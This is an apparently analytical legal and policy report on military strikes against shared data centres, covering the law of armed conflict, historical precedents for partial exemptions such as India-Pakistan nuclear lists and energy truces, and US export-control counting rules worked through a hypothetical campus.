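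The military results of these attacks are hard to see, because neither an army nor its cloud provider would be likely to announce that a strike had slowed the army's targeting software for a day. The lack of any known military effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none. People trying to pay for taxis noticed the civilian effects within minutes, so public accounts of these attacks probably overstate the civilian share of the damage. Attackers must still presume that a building is civilian when they are in doubt.

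### How backup copies reduce the military gain

Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of an army's data still brings a definite military advantage, but only a small one. MiroHost lost its whole Kyiv data centre in a strike, yet the attack affected only about one customer in 20, because the company had already reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. An army could reserve backup capacity in the same way, so destroying one copy of its data might gain an attacker little.

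An army that rents 20 of the 1,000 servers in a hall might run the same software in three such halls, in separate buildings, any one of which can do the work alone. An attacker who burns one hall destroys 980 civilian servers and perhaps interrupts the software for a few minutes. To stop it, the attacker would have to burn all three halls, destroying 2,940 civilian servers. If the army also kept a fourth copy in Poland, the software would still run after all three halls had burned.

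UNIDIR warns that a government determined to cut off its enemy's cloud might feel compelled to attack data centres in neutral countries, which could widen the war. Ukraine is the obvious example of a country with systems abroad, since DIESL reports that it moved critical government and banking systems out of the country in 2022. Russia's data-localisation rules and Western sanctions instead concentrated its most important systems at home. DIESL judges that this makes Russia more exposed than Ukraine.

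Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but strikes disabled all or part of three within four days. An attacker can defeat backups by hitting enough sites quickly, but civilian losses rise sharply when the remaining sites can no longer take over the work.

Copies also need spare machines to run on. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that customers already occupied nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity, and Moscow reportedly had only about 50 megawatts of data centre capacity free. When capacity is that scarce, destroying a data centre leaves some customers without computing power.

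After the strikes, President Putin signed a decree requiring private data-centre operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity, which the state can claim at 24 hours' notice. TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* describes this as emergency government use. If the state uses this power to give the army's systems priority, a strike on a shared site will take computing away from civilian users such as shops and clinics before it affects the army. That would weaken the case for bombing shared data centres to hurt an army.

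The decree also creates a risk for operators, because Ukraine could argue that every private data centre in Russia now has an intended state use. That argument would not be enough under the standard Schmitt defends, which requires reliable evidence that the army in particular was going to use the building attacked.

### Services restored and data lost

Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf got their services running again elsewhere, but some lost data for good.

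Mint reports that in September, six months after the strikes, Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at the two affected facilities. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. The Slovene newspaper Delo reports in *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* that Amazon judged some customers' data permanently lost and stopped charging for services in the affected areas.

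An unknown number of customers did not recover. Some of them had probably paid for copies but kept them too close to the originals, in a second building that drones also hit. Similarly, Alexander Savitsky, who runs a Russian dating app with about 8,000 users, said his company could not reach its backup database after the Sasovo strike because the backup was also in Yandex's cloud. He had no confirmation that any data was lost.

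An attacker who judges civilian harm by how quickly services return would underestimate it. People noticed the payments outage in Dubai at once, but it was temporary, while the lost files attracted little attention until September. The loss of those files may be the most lasting damage in the Gulf, but whether the law counts it as harm depends on the unsettled dispute over whether data is an "object".

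The fires can also harm people nearby. The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity, warns that burning generators, fuel and batteries can release oil, heavy metals and carcinogenic smoke, according to HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고*. Some fire-suppression chemicals produce corrosive hydrogen fluoride when heated. The charity says very little data exists on how much pollution the 2026 strikes caused.

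### Hardware that Russia cannot easily replace

Destroyed chips are a more lasting loss for Russia than for Amazon, which can buy more from American suppliers. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told Politico that Russia has to import most data centre hardware, and sanctions and high world demand make this difficult. LB.ua reports that buying advanced chips through third countries takes longer and costs several times as much, and that repairs could take months. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity.

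Export controls increase what an attacker gains from a strike on a data centre, because the enemy cannot simply order new servers. They also increase the civilian loss, since banks and shops in the building need new servers too. LB.ua argues that destroying servers may be more effective than a cyberattack because they are hard to replace. A strike may do more lasting damage, but a cyberattack can be much more selective. According to Georgia Tech's article, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a data centre linked to the Russian military in 2024.

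It is unclear how much computing Ukraine destroyed. The Yandex supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. A satellite image from 20 October shows heavy destruction at Sasovo, but TechRadar reports a belief that all three machines survived and that Yandex has moved them or is moving them. Shakirov said that nobody knew the real damage. Fortune's headline, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), is stronger than the evidence supports.

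Setting back a rival's AI industry would not be enough to make the strikes lawful. Yandex trained its own language model on these machines, and Ukraine would have to show that the Russian army used them or was about to. Without that evidence, the argument would resemble the American position that industries sustaining a war are lawful targets, which most governments reject.

The decree that reserves capacity for the state also lets Russian companies temporarily use foreign data centres, with official approval. According to Kommersant's sources, some have started moving work to Kazakhstan and others are considering Belarus. American export controls could still apply there. Russia is one of the restricted countries in the November rule, so a supplier would need a licence to send advanced chips to a Kazakh data centre if it knew the centre was renting more than 12 million TPP to Russian companies.

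## Whether limited exemptions have held in the past

Even a government that can tell civilian from military work gains little from a partial exemption that its rival will not honor. Governments have tried these exemptions for nuclear sites, power grids, supercomputers and chip factories. Some have lasted for decades, while others ended within days.

### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to any such attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed an agreement to that effect on 31 December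 1988. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reconstructs this history from declassified documents, news reports and interviews.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has three articles. It bars each country from any action aimed at damaging the other's reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, or any other site that holds nuclear material. It protects civilian and military sites equally, so a plant that makes material for bombs has the same protection as one that generates electricity. The two governments therefore never had to agree on how to classify each site. The agreement does not protect an air base a few kilometres from a reactor.

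Under their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, India and Pakistan must tell each other the latitude and longitude of those sites every 1 January, and report any changes. Nobody checks the lists. During the negotiations Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India suspected it would lead to inspections, and Pakistan dropped it in June 1988.

The coordinates are deliberately vague. In the 1999 lists, the only public ones, both countries gave positions to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or about 2 kilometres. Mehmood calculates that each listed site could lie anywhere in a circle of radius 3 to 6 kilometres, an area of up to 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two governments gave only the position of a nearby town. These coordinates are too imprecise to aim a missile but good enough to tell a pilot which area to avoid.

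Anonymous Pakistani officials complained to a journalist in January 1992 that India's first list left out important sites. Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not breach the agreement, because each side may choose what to include. The agreement's wording gives this argument little support, since each country must report the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", which most readers would take to mean all of them. But neither government has ever publicly accused the other of breaking this duty, so both probably prefer to keep some sites secret.

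Mehmood found no verified case of India or Pakistan planning or carrying out an attack on the other's nuclear sites since 1988, a period that includes a war in 1999 and air strikes in 2019. The closest call he describes was a false alarm in May 1998. On the morning of its own nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned the Indian high commissioner over reports that India and Israel were about to bomb its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by the agreement.

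The fighting of May 2025 was a harder test. After gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May. On the night of 9 May it hit at least eleven more, including the Nur Khan and Sargodha air bases, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Rumours spread that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. India denied it, and Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* reports that Pakistan also denied that India had hit a nuclear storage site. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, The Independent reported. Because the lists are secret, outsiders could not have known whether a strike on the Kirana Hills would have broken the agreement.

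That spring, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed the sharing of rivers since 1960, and Pakistan claimed the right to suspend every agreement with India, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*. The two governments still exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row, although relations remained frozen, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

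Analysts disagree about how much credit the agreement deserves. *Risky Business* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits it with restraining both countries in 2025. It attributes the agreement's survival to their fear of radioactive fallout, which could reach the attacker's own territory. Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, thinks that nuclear weapons deter such attacks and that the agreement is mostly symbolic. Mehmood replies that it lets both armies keep their air defences around nuclear sites at lower alert, and that a commander now needs political permission to hit one. His evidence for the effect on military planning is thin, because the plans are secret and he has to presume that both armies program their weapons to avoid the listed coordinates. India and Pakistan would probably have avoided each other's reactors anyway, but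 the lists make an accidental strike less likely.

India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 that the agreement should also cover cities and economic centres. Pakistan refused because its conventional forces are weaker and it relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation against such targets. In 1994 it offered to discuss the idea if India withdrew troops and long-range weapons from the border, which India would not do. Both countries have kept to the existing exemption, which restricts them about equally, but the proposed extension would have restricted Pakistan more.

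### Energy truces between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have had much less success in exempting their energy systems, which serve both soldiers and households. In March 2025 President Putin agreed in a call with President Trump to stop attacking energy infrastructure for thirty days, and Ukraine did the same. The Kremlin's published list of covered sites included refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams. No neutral body monitored the truce, which lapsed in April after each government had accused the other of repeated violations. The Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* pointed out that the timing seemed to favour Russia, which had concentrated its attacks on the Ukrainian grid in the winter months.

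Ukraine offered another truce on 9 December 2025 and the Kremlin rejected it, according to Odessa Journal's *ISW*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. President Zelensky said that a short truce would begin after talks on 23 and 24 January 2026 and last until the next round, then due on 1 February, according to Ukrinform's *Kremlin to present 'energy truce' as concession in future negotiations*. The next round was delayed. On 2 February Trump told reporters that Putin had agreed to the pause, and within hours Russia launched its largest missile and drone attack of the year so far, according to FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of people lost heat, water or electricity in temperatures as low as minus 20 degrees, according to Khakova's *Russia broke the energy ceasefire. The West can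 enforce one that lasts* (2026).

It is unclear whether Russia gave anything up during those days. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia used them to stockpile missiles and shifted its attacks to Ukrainian logistics. Pavel Baev, a Russia specialist, notes in PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* that Russia usually follows a massed strike with five or six days of lighter drone attacks. A truce no longer than that is hard to distinguish from Russia's ordinary practice, even for someone tracking every launch.

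Washington tried again for an energy truce in September 2026, after Ukrainian strikes on refineries and the war in Iran had pushed up the price of diesel. The Kremlin called the proposal "a very good idea" but did not accept it, according to Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026). Trump privately doubted that Putin would agree before winter, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's push for a Ukraine energy truce runs into a Putin problem*. On 11 October he nevertheless announced that an "energy ceasefire" had begun, but he gave no details and Moscow did not immediately comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says Russia and Ukraine reach ‘energy ceasefire’ but gives no details*.

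An unnamed White House official explained the same day that Trump had meant a possible agreement whose first version would protect only oil refineries. UA.News' *Despite the ceasefire, Russia continues to target Ukraine's energy sector* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's objection that this would let Russia go on bombing Ukrainian power stations all winter. The Irish Times' *Trump's energy ceasefire is unfair to Ukraine* reports that Ukraine has one refinery, which Russia has hit many times, while Russia has 38. Ukrainian drones had struck 21 of those and at times disabled up to 30 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. The same rule for both sides would have made Ukraine give up one of its most effective campaigns, while Russia gave up almost nothing.

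Zelensky had asked for a clear list of sites that neither side could hit, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Three days after Trump's announcement, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that nobody had yet defined what the truce covered, Kommersant reported. Zelensky said Russia had attacked six Ukrainian energy facilities on 12 October alone. Ukraine did not strike Russian energy sites for three days, then hit the Ryazan refinery on 15 October, according to Baev's *Russian Diesel Deal And Energy Ceasefire Expose Moscow’s Limits*. Zelensky later said in Oslo that he had offered to spare the sensitive parts of Russia's energy sector if Russia spared Ukraine's, and that "Putin said no", according to Interfax-Ukraine.

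A truce that covers one kind of target leaves an army free to hit others. In January Russia switched to attacking logistics. In October Ukraine struck the Sberbank data centre at Balakovo during its own three-day pause in strikes on energy targets. The pause did not cause Ukraine's attacks on data centres, which had begun the week before, but the American proposal would not have stopped them.

European governments renewed the idea in November. A group of Ukraine's allies called on Russia to accept an energy truce for the whole winter, according to UNN's *Russia was offered an energy truce for the entire winter* (2026), and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a similar appeal on 25 November. Peskov answered the next day that Russia "owes nothing to anyone", according to UA.News' *Peskov rejected the idea of an energy truce between Ukraine and Russia*. On 29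 November he said that Putin was ready for peace talks, including with Europeans, according to Soha's *Kremlin* (2026), but Russia still refused an energy truce. No truce was in force at the start of December 2026.

Two weeks before Trump's announcement, Atalan (2026) wrote *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He argues that a truce can hold only with a narrow register of protected targets, independent satellite checks, and graduated responses to violations. The register would settle in advance the question Peskov said was open in October. Satellite images would help outsiders judge the accusations both governments made in 2025, at least for damage large enough to see. Graduated responses would let the victim of a single violation answer it without abandoning the truce.

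These remedies are sensible for a truce that both sides want, but they give Russia no reason to want one in winter. Russia has said that a pause would give Ukraine a breathing space. Khakova would use outside pressure to give Russia a reason, through tougher sanctions on its oil and gas and more weapons for Ukraine. India and Pakistan have managed without satellites, inspectors or agreed penalties because both already feared the result of a breach.

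### India's civilian and military reactors

Export controls have a longer history of partial exemptions, and the largest also concerns India. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, generally refused to supply any state that did not accept international inspection of all its nuclear sites. In 2005 the United States offered to help lift the ban for India if it separated its civilian nuclear programme from its military one.

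India's plan of March 2006 classed 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, as civilian. India kept the other eight, its fast breeder reactors and its weapons sites outside inspection, and could use them to make plutonium for bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the exemption in September 2008, which let India buy uranium and reactors for its civilian sites. In return, India accepted permanent IAEA inspections of those sites and repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons again.

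IAEA inspectors count fuel as it enters and leaves a reactor and use cameras and seals to monitor it in between. India brought the 14 reactors under inspection by the end of 2014, on schedule, and the IAEA has not reported that any of their fuel went to weapons. The arrangement has now lasted 18 years.

Critics argue that this condition doesn't stop the exemption from helping India's weapons programme, because foreign uranium in civilian reactors frees Indian uranium for weapons even if no inspected fuel is moved. One of India's 220-megawatt reactors uses very roughly 35 tonnes of natural uranium a year. If that uranium comes from Kazakhstan, India can use 35 tonnes of its own for something else. In a reactor that India runs to make weapons plutonium, a tonne of uranium yields a little under a kilogram, so 35 tonnes could provide about 30 kilograms, enough for six warheads a year at 5 kilograms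 each. The physicists Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana, with two colleagues, made the general argument in 2006. K. Subrahmanyam, one of India's leading strategists, had openly recommended the idea in 2005, writing that India should classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and keep its own uranium for weapons.

Ashley Tellis, who had advised the State Department on the deal, replied that India had enough uranium in the ground for a far larger arsenal than it wanted, and that its shortage came from slow mining and milling. The quantities give his argument some support. Dhruva, India's main reactor for weapons plutonium, needs only about 30 tonnes of uranium a year, while the power reactors need several hundred, so a government that cared most about weapons could always fuel Dhruva first. The power reactors went short, and by 2008 they were running at about half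 their capacity. On this view, the imports mostly increased electricity generation.

The main question is whether a shortage of uranium limited India's weapons programme. It would have if India wanted to use some of its eight uninspected power reactors to make weapons plutonium. That requires changing the fuel about seven times as often, so one small reactor would need over 200 tonnes of uranium a year. In 2008, only imports for the civilian reactors could have made that much available. Nobody has shown publicly that India has used its power reactors this way. Its arsenal has grown to an estimated 172 warheads in 2024, but Pakistan, which had received no exemption, had an estimated 170 by then. Pakistan still objects, and in October 2026 it said that "discriminatory" nuclear exemptions and selective safeguards were undermining non-proliferation in South Asia, according to Sputnik's Arabic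 service.

The same question decides the case of the Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia for its online shop and uses its own chips for a military contract. An inspector at the civilian site cannot answer it, because the answer depends on how scarce chips are at the military site.

### Supercomputers under supervision

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, then one of the fastest computers in the world, to forecast the monsoon. American defence officials worried that it could also help to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1987 the United States approved a smaller, single-processor version for a weather centre in New Delhi. The licence restricted the machine to agreed work, and Cray employees on site monitored what it ran. No public evidence has emerged that India used it for weapons.

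The supervision worked partly because it covered only one machine, in one room, serving one public body with one main task. A job that did not look like weather forecasting would have stood out. The American government could also limit the exemption by choosing which machine to allow. In 1977 it had refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a powerful Cyber 76 for weather research.

The restrictions also had a drawback for the exporter. India founded its own supercomputing centre, C-DAC, in 1988, and the centre produced its first parallel machine in 1991. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly warned that American controls could help Chinese chipmakers.

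Supervision became impractical when fast computers became ordinary goods. By the 1990s American companies were selling thousands of machines that would once have needed guards, and officials relied on the buyer's declaration and occasional visits after delivery. In 1997 they learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian research in China had ended up at a military institute in Changsha. Sun later got the machine back.

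### South Korean chip factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, run factories in the Chinese cities of Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which would have cut off the factories' supply of American tools and parts, but Washington gave them a one-year reprieve. In October 2023 it made them validated end users, with no end date. Chinese-owned factories with similar technology remained under the restrictions.

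The exemption depended on who owned the factory and on what the companies did with the equipment. The companies could use it only at the named sites and for civilian purposes, and they had to keep records and accept visits from American officials. Nobody tried to control who eventually used the memory chips, which go into phones and servers of every kind.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw the approvals at the end of the year. It described the programme as a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, and did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running but not what they needed to expand or upgrade, and it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year. At the end of December it replaced the open-ended approvals with annual licences for 2026,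 and the factories kept working.

Compliance therefore did not protect the exemption. Washington abolished the data-centre version of the programme in November 2026, also through a change of policy. A company that plans to run a factory or a computing cluster for ten years would reasonably discount a promise that one official notice can end, and would have less reason to spend money on meeting the conditions.

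Washington could easily reverse its decision because chip factories need a steady supply of parts. It has less leverage over a data centre, whose servers can run for years after delivery, although the operator will want newer chips before long.

### Why some lasted

The two arrangements that have lasted longest apply to whole sites. India and Pakistan list and protect entire nuclear sites, including military ones. The 2008 exemption divided India's reactors into civilian and military groups before inspectors arrived, and no listed reactor is supposed to serve both programmes. The Cray had no military users. None of these cases involved sparing civilian work in a building, or on a machine, that was also used for military work. The energy truces came closer, since the same grid supplies barracks and flats, but even they would have protected whole power stations and refineries.

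The agreement between India and Pakistan does not need inspectors, because each state would know at once if the other bombed one of its reactors. A breach of a promise about what happens inside a building may leave no outward sign, so the IAEA and Cray's staff had to be on site.

The states that kept their promises also had a continuing reason to keep them. India needs uranium deliveries every year, and its suppliers can stop them. India and Pakistan each have reactors within easy reach of the other's aircraft. Ukraine and Russia had no such balance in October 2026, when Ukraine had one refinery to protect and Russia had 38.

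### Where computing differs

Data centres are fixed and large, and the biggest are few enough to list. Yandex, Sberbank and VK have twelve large ones between them. Two hostile states could exchange lists of data centres every January, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear sites, and promise not to attack them, whatever software they ran. But each state could then run its targeting software safely in a listed data centre. A reactor gives an army no comparable help in current fighting, so an enemy gives up less by sparing it.

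The fear that sustains the nuclear agreement, that fallout from a bombed reactor can drift back over the attacker's own cities, also does not apply to data centres. Smoke from a data centre endangers its neighbours, but the attacker's population is safe unless it relies on the same cloud services. The attacker still risks retaliation, but that risk has not been enough to deter strikes between Russia and Ukraine.

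A mutual ban on striking data centres would probably favour Russia, as one on refineries would have. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia has concentrated its own at home. Ukraine might still accept if Russia offered something else, such as sparing power stations, but the deal would then cover more than computing.

For export controls, the closest equivalent to the 2008 arrangement would be to inspect some data centres and leave others to the military. Computing is much harder to account for than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can weigh and seal fuel, measure the plutonium that forms in it, and tell a rod that has spent a year in a reactor from a fresh one. But a chip that has run targeting software for a year is physically the same as one that has run shopping recommendations. Inspectors would therefore need records made while the software was running,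 which the operator would usually keep.

Cray's staff could watch every job because the weather centre had agreed to it and had few secrets. A commercial cloud has thousands of customers and sells them privacy as part of the service. An operator could supervise a separate cluster for one customer in the same way, if the customer consented and the exporter paid for the staff. On a shared cluster, the supervisors would also have to read the work of other customers, such as banks and clinics.

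## One shared data centre under both sets of rules

This section uses an invented campus with 10,000 H100-class chips, 2,500 in each of four halls. The host country is at war with a neighbour, and its military intelligence service rents 2,500 of the chips to sort drone footage. Hospitals and banks rent 6,800, and an online retailer headquartered in China rents the other 700. The host is not under an American arms embargo, and it is not one of the countries that face extra licensing under the November 2026 rule. The neighbour's commanders must decide what they may bomb, and the operator and its suppliers must decide whether they need an American licence.

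### Where the military's chips stand

Sorting drone footage plainly contributes to military action. How much of the campus it exposes to attack depends on the layout.

If each hall is a separate building and the military rents all of one, the two main readings of the law agree that the military's building is a target and that the attacker must count any damage to the other three as civilian harm. Equipment the buildings share may also be a military objective. A substation that feeds all four, for example, also feeds the military's computers. Bombing it would leave every server intact, but the hospitals and banks would go offline when the backup generators ran out of fuel. On the American and Israeli whole-object reading, the attacker would give no weight to the loss of the substation's civilian use. The Red Cross would count it, though the law has not settled whether losing a service matters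 when nobody is hurt.

If all four halls are under one roof and the military still uses only one of them, the whole-object reading makes the entire building a target, and the 7,500 civilian chips in it do not count. On the Red Cross reading, they all count if the attacker can tell which halls are civilian, and the attacker must hit the military hall alone if that is feasible. Some supporters of the whole-object reading limit it to objects that an attacker cannot divide, so heavy fire walls between the halls might help the hospitals on either reading, provided the attacker knew about the walls.

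In a pooled cloud, military work runs on whichever 2,500 chips are free, about 625 in each hall on average, and a hospital's software may use the same machines an hour later. Every hall then hosts military work, so the whole campus is exposed to attack even if the halls are separate buildings. The Red Cross reading helps civilians much less here, because the attacker may be unable to identify any server as solely civilian.

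| Where the military's 2,500 chips are | Chips in the target | Civilian chips that count, whole-object reading | Civilian chips that count, Red Cross reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own building | 2,500 | None inside the target | None inside the target |
| In one hall of a four-hall building | 10,000 | 0 of 7,500 | Up to 7,500 |
| Pooled across all four halls | 10,000 | 0 of 7,500 | Only those the attacker can identify, perhaps none |

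In every layout, the attacker must also weigh expected deaths and injuries among technicians, neighbours and patients.

The attacker needs better evidence as the military's work spreads. According to Klonowska and Schmitt in Just Security, how much doubt the law tolerates depends partly on the value of the expected result and on how badly civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. A mistake about the pooled campus would deprive civilian users of 10,000 chips, compared with 2,500 for one freestanding building, but outsiders can learn least about the pooled campus.

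### Adding a backup

In a variant of this case, the military has a full backup in another country, with copies of its files and 2,500 spare chips that can take over within minutes. The spare chips matter as much as the files, because a military with copies of its files but no chips to run its AI on would still lose a lot.

The full backup makes the clearest difference when the military has one hall in a shared building. On the Red Cross reading, burning 7,500 civilian chips to interrupt the military's work for a few minutes would very probably be excessive. On the whole-object reading, the attacker weighs its small gain only against harm to people and neighbouring property, so a strike at night on a nearly empty building could still be lawful. If the military has its own building, a strike remains lawful on both readings but achieves little. On the pooled campus, the strike would again be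 harder to justify on the Red Cross reading, but only to the extent that the attacker could identify civilian machines to count.

These answers follow Klonowska and Schmitt's view that a backup only reduces the military advantage. On Alcala and Nasu's view, the backup could protect the campus in every layout, and on UNIDIR's view, it would not change any of the answers.

### Counting the retailer's chips

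Whether anyone needs a licence depends first on the retailer, the only tenant from a restricted country. At about 16,000 TPP each, its 700 chips total 11.2 million, which is under the 12 million limit in section 744.24, so nobody needs a licence. If the retailer rented 800, the total would be 12.8 million. Both the next delivery of chips to the campus and the operator's allocation of the extra 100 to the retailer would then need a licence. With the H100's more exact score of 15,832, the retailer could rent at most 757 chips without exceeding the limit.

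The retailer could also exceed the threshold without renting anything more on the campus. For example, it could rent 100 chips at another of the operator's sites. The Bureau would add them to the 700 if the operator ran the two sites as one linked cloud, but not if it ran them separately. Newer chips could also put the retailer over the threshold. If the operator replaced the retailer's 700 chips with 700 of Nvidia's newer B300s, the total would rise to 37.8 million.

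The military's backup makes it more likely that the two sites count as linked. It works only if the sites can copy data and take over each other's work, which is very close to the Bureau's definition of linked sites. An operator that builds this connection for the army and runs its whole cloud over it would probably have to count the retailer's chips at both sites together. The backup could therefore bring the campus under the licence requirement, even though it makes the campus a less valuable military target.

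| Who uses the computing | Chips | TPP at 16,000 a chip | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, on the campus | 700 | 11.2 million | No |
| Retailer, on the campus | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Retailer, 700 on the campus and 100 at a linked site | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Retailer, 700 on the campus and 100 at an unlinked site | 800 | 11.2 million and 1.6 million, counted separately | No |
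| Retailer with 700 and a Chinese-owned bank with 100 | 800 | 12.8 million together | Unclear |
| Retailer, all for product recommendations | 800 | 12.8 million | No, if the supplier reports it |

The operator could not avoid the rule by buying servers from a maker outside the United States. American export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers cannot use this exemption for Nvidia chips if they know the servers are going to a data centre above the limit.

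### Several restricted tenants

For the Chinese-owned bank, the answer depends on whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined. The provision refers to "companies", which suggests a combined total. The definition of "aggregate TPP" requires operators to add up the scores of the chips in a group, but does not specify whether the group is one tenant's chips or every restricted tenant's. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve the question. WilmerHale describes the limit as counting the access of all covered companies together, while Katten describes it as counting the computing provided to a single company. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to raise the counting method in its comments on the rule.

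Both interpretations produce odd results. If the Bureau counts each company alone, the operator could replace most of its hospitals and banks with nine more Chinese tenants using 700 chips each. Together with the retailer, they would use 7,000 chips, or about 112 million TPP, without needing a licence under section 744.24. The Bureau's older 50 per cent test would not cover them either, because each would use 7 per cent of the campus. If the Bureau adds tenants together, sixteen small firms with 50 chips each would trigger the licence requirement, though none could train a large model on 50 chips.

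The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about computing on a scale that can train or run advanced models, which fits a limit for each company. But ten restricted tenants could then together use ten times that limit, and the Bureau also says it wants to undermine these companies' access to significant volumes of advanced chips. A cautious operator would add its restricted tenants' computing together until the Bureau says whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined.

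The operator would also have to decide which tenants are restricted. Under the main provision, this depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a wider group that includes companies owned or controlled from a restricted country. A local bank with a dominant Chinese shareholder might belong to that group without having a Chinese parent. The rule could even cover computing used by a wholly local bank if the bank trained a fraud-detection model on the campus and supplied it to the retailer, since it applies to computing provided "for" a restricted company as well as to one. The operator would then have to work out how many of the bank's chips to count.

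Dedicated servers create a separate uncertainty under the older test. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) questions whether data centres can still offer Chinese customers bare-metal servers, which are whole machines rented to a single customer. The Bureau's explanation refers to a data centre's total computing, of which the retailer uses 7 per cent. If officials looked at each machine instead, the retailer would be the only user of the 700 chips it rents. The servers that an attacker can most easily recognise as civilian would then be the most likely to need a licence.

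### Changing the work to product recommendations

If the retailer uses all 800 chips to rank products for its shoppers, the November rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems applies and nobody needs a licence. The answer is less clear if it uses 100 of them to write product descriptions, which the exemption does not cover. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering computing that the data centre provides exclusively for recommender systems. On that description, the Bureau would leave out 700 chips and count the other 100, which come to only 1.6 million TPP. WilmerHale writes that the exemption applies when the data centre provides computing only for a recommender system. On that wording, a single other use might make all 800 chips count.

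The retailer can change its software overnight, and only the operator could notice. If the retailer trained a chatbot on the 800 chips instead, the Bureau would treat the change as a new transfer, even though no chip had moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that section 744.24 allows none of the usual licence exceptions unless the Bureau says otherwise.

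### Why the two sets of rules divide the campus differently

The data centre is a target because of its military tenant, but the licence requirement applies because of its foreign-owned tenant. Military intelligence uses 40 million TPP, more than three times the limit in section 744.24, but that limit does not apply to the host's own armed forces. The retailer's chips have the same protection from attack as other civilian property, wherever the retailer is headquartered.

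An attacker looks at a data centre's walls and at the power lines and cooling pipes through which damage spreads, while export officials look at company ownership and network links. According to National Law Review, the Bureau told exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, a threshold that a campus of 10,000 H100s would exceed. Under the new test, only the restricted tenants' share counts, whatever the size of the site.

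As a result, a remedy under one set of rules does little under the other. Moving the military into its own building reduces the target from 10,000 chips to 2,500 but leaves the retailer's count unchanged, while evicting the retailer removes the licence problem but doesn't change the target. For the hospitals, a missile may burn their servers, whereas a refused licence leaves the existing machines running and stops the operator from adding new ones.

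### What a partial exemption would need

Sparing the hospitals and banks under both sets of rules would require a declared boundary, separate power and cooling, outside checks, notice of changes and a rule for breaches. Export control already has some of these, but the law of armed conflict has hardly any for data centres.

The operator would have to declare two boundaries, one around the military and one around the restricted companies. On the hypothetical campus, the military could have a building to itself, and the Chinese tenants could share a fixed pool of at most 757 chips that the operator does not link to other sites. The November rule already makes the operator disclose part of the second boundary, because suppliers must ask who owns its customers. No procedure exists for declaring the military boundary to an enemy, and an army would be reluctant to use one because the declaration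 would show the enemy which building to bomb. The host would need something in return, such as a promise not to attack the other three buildings.

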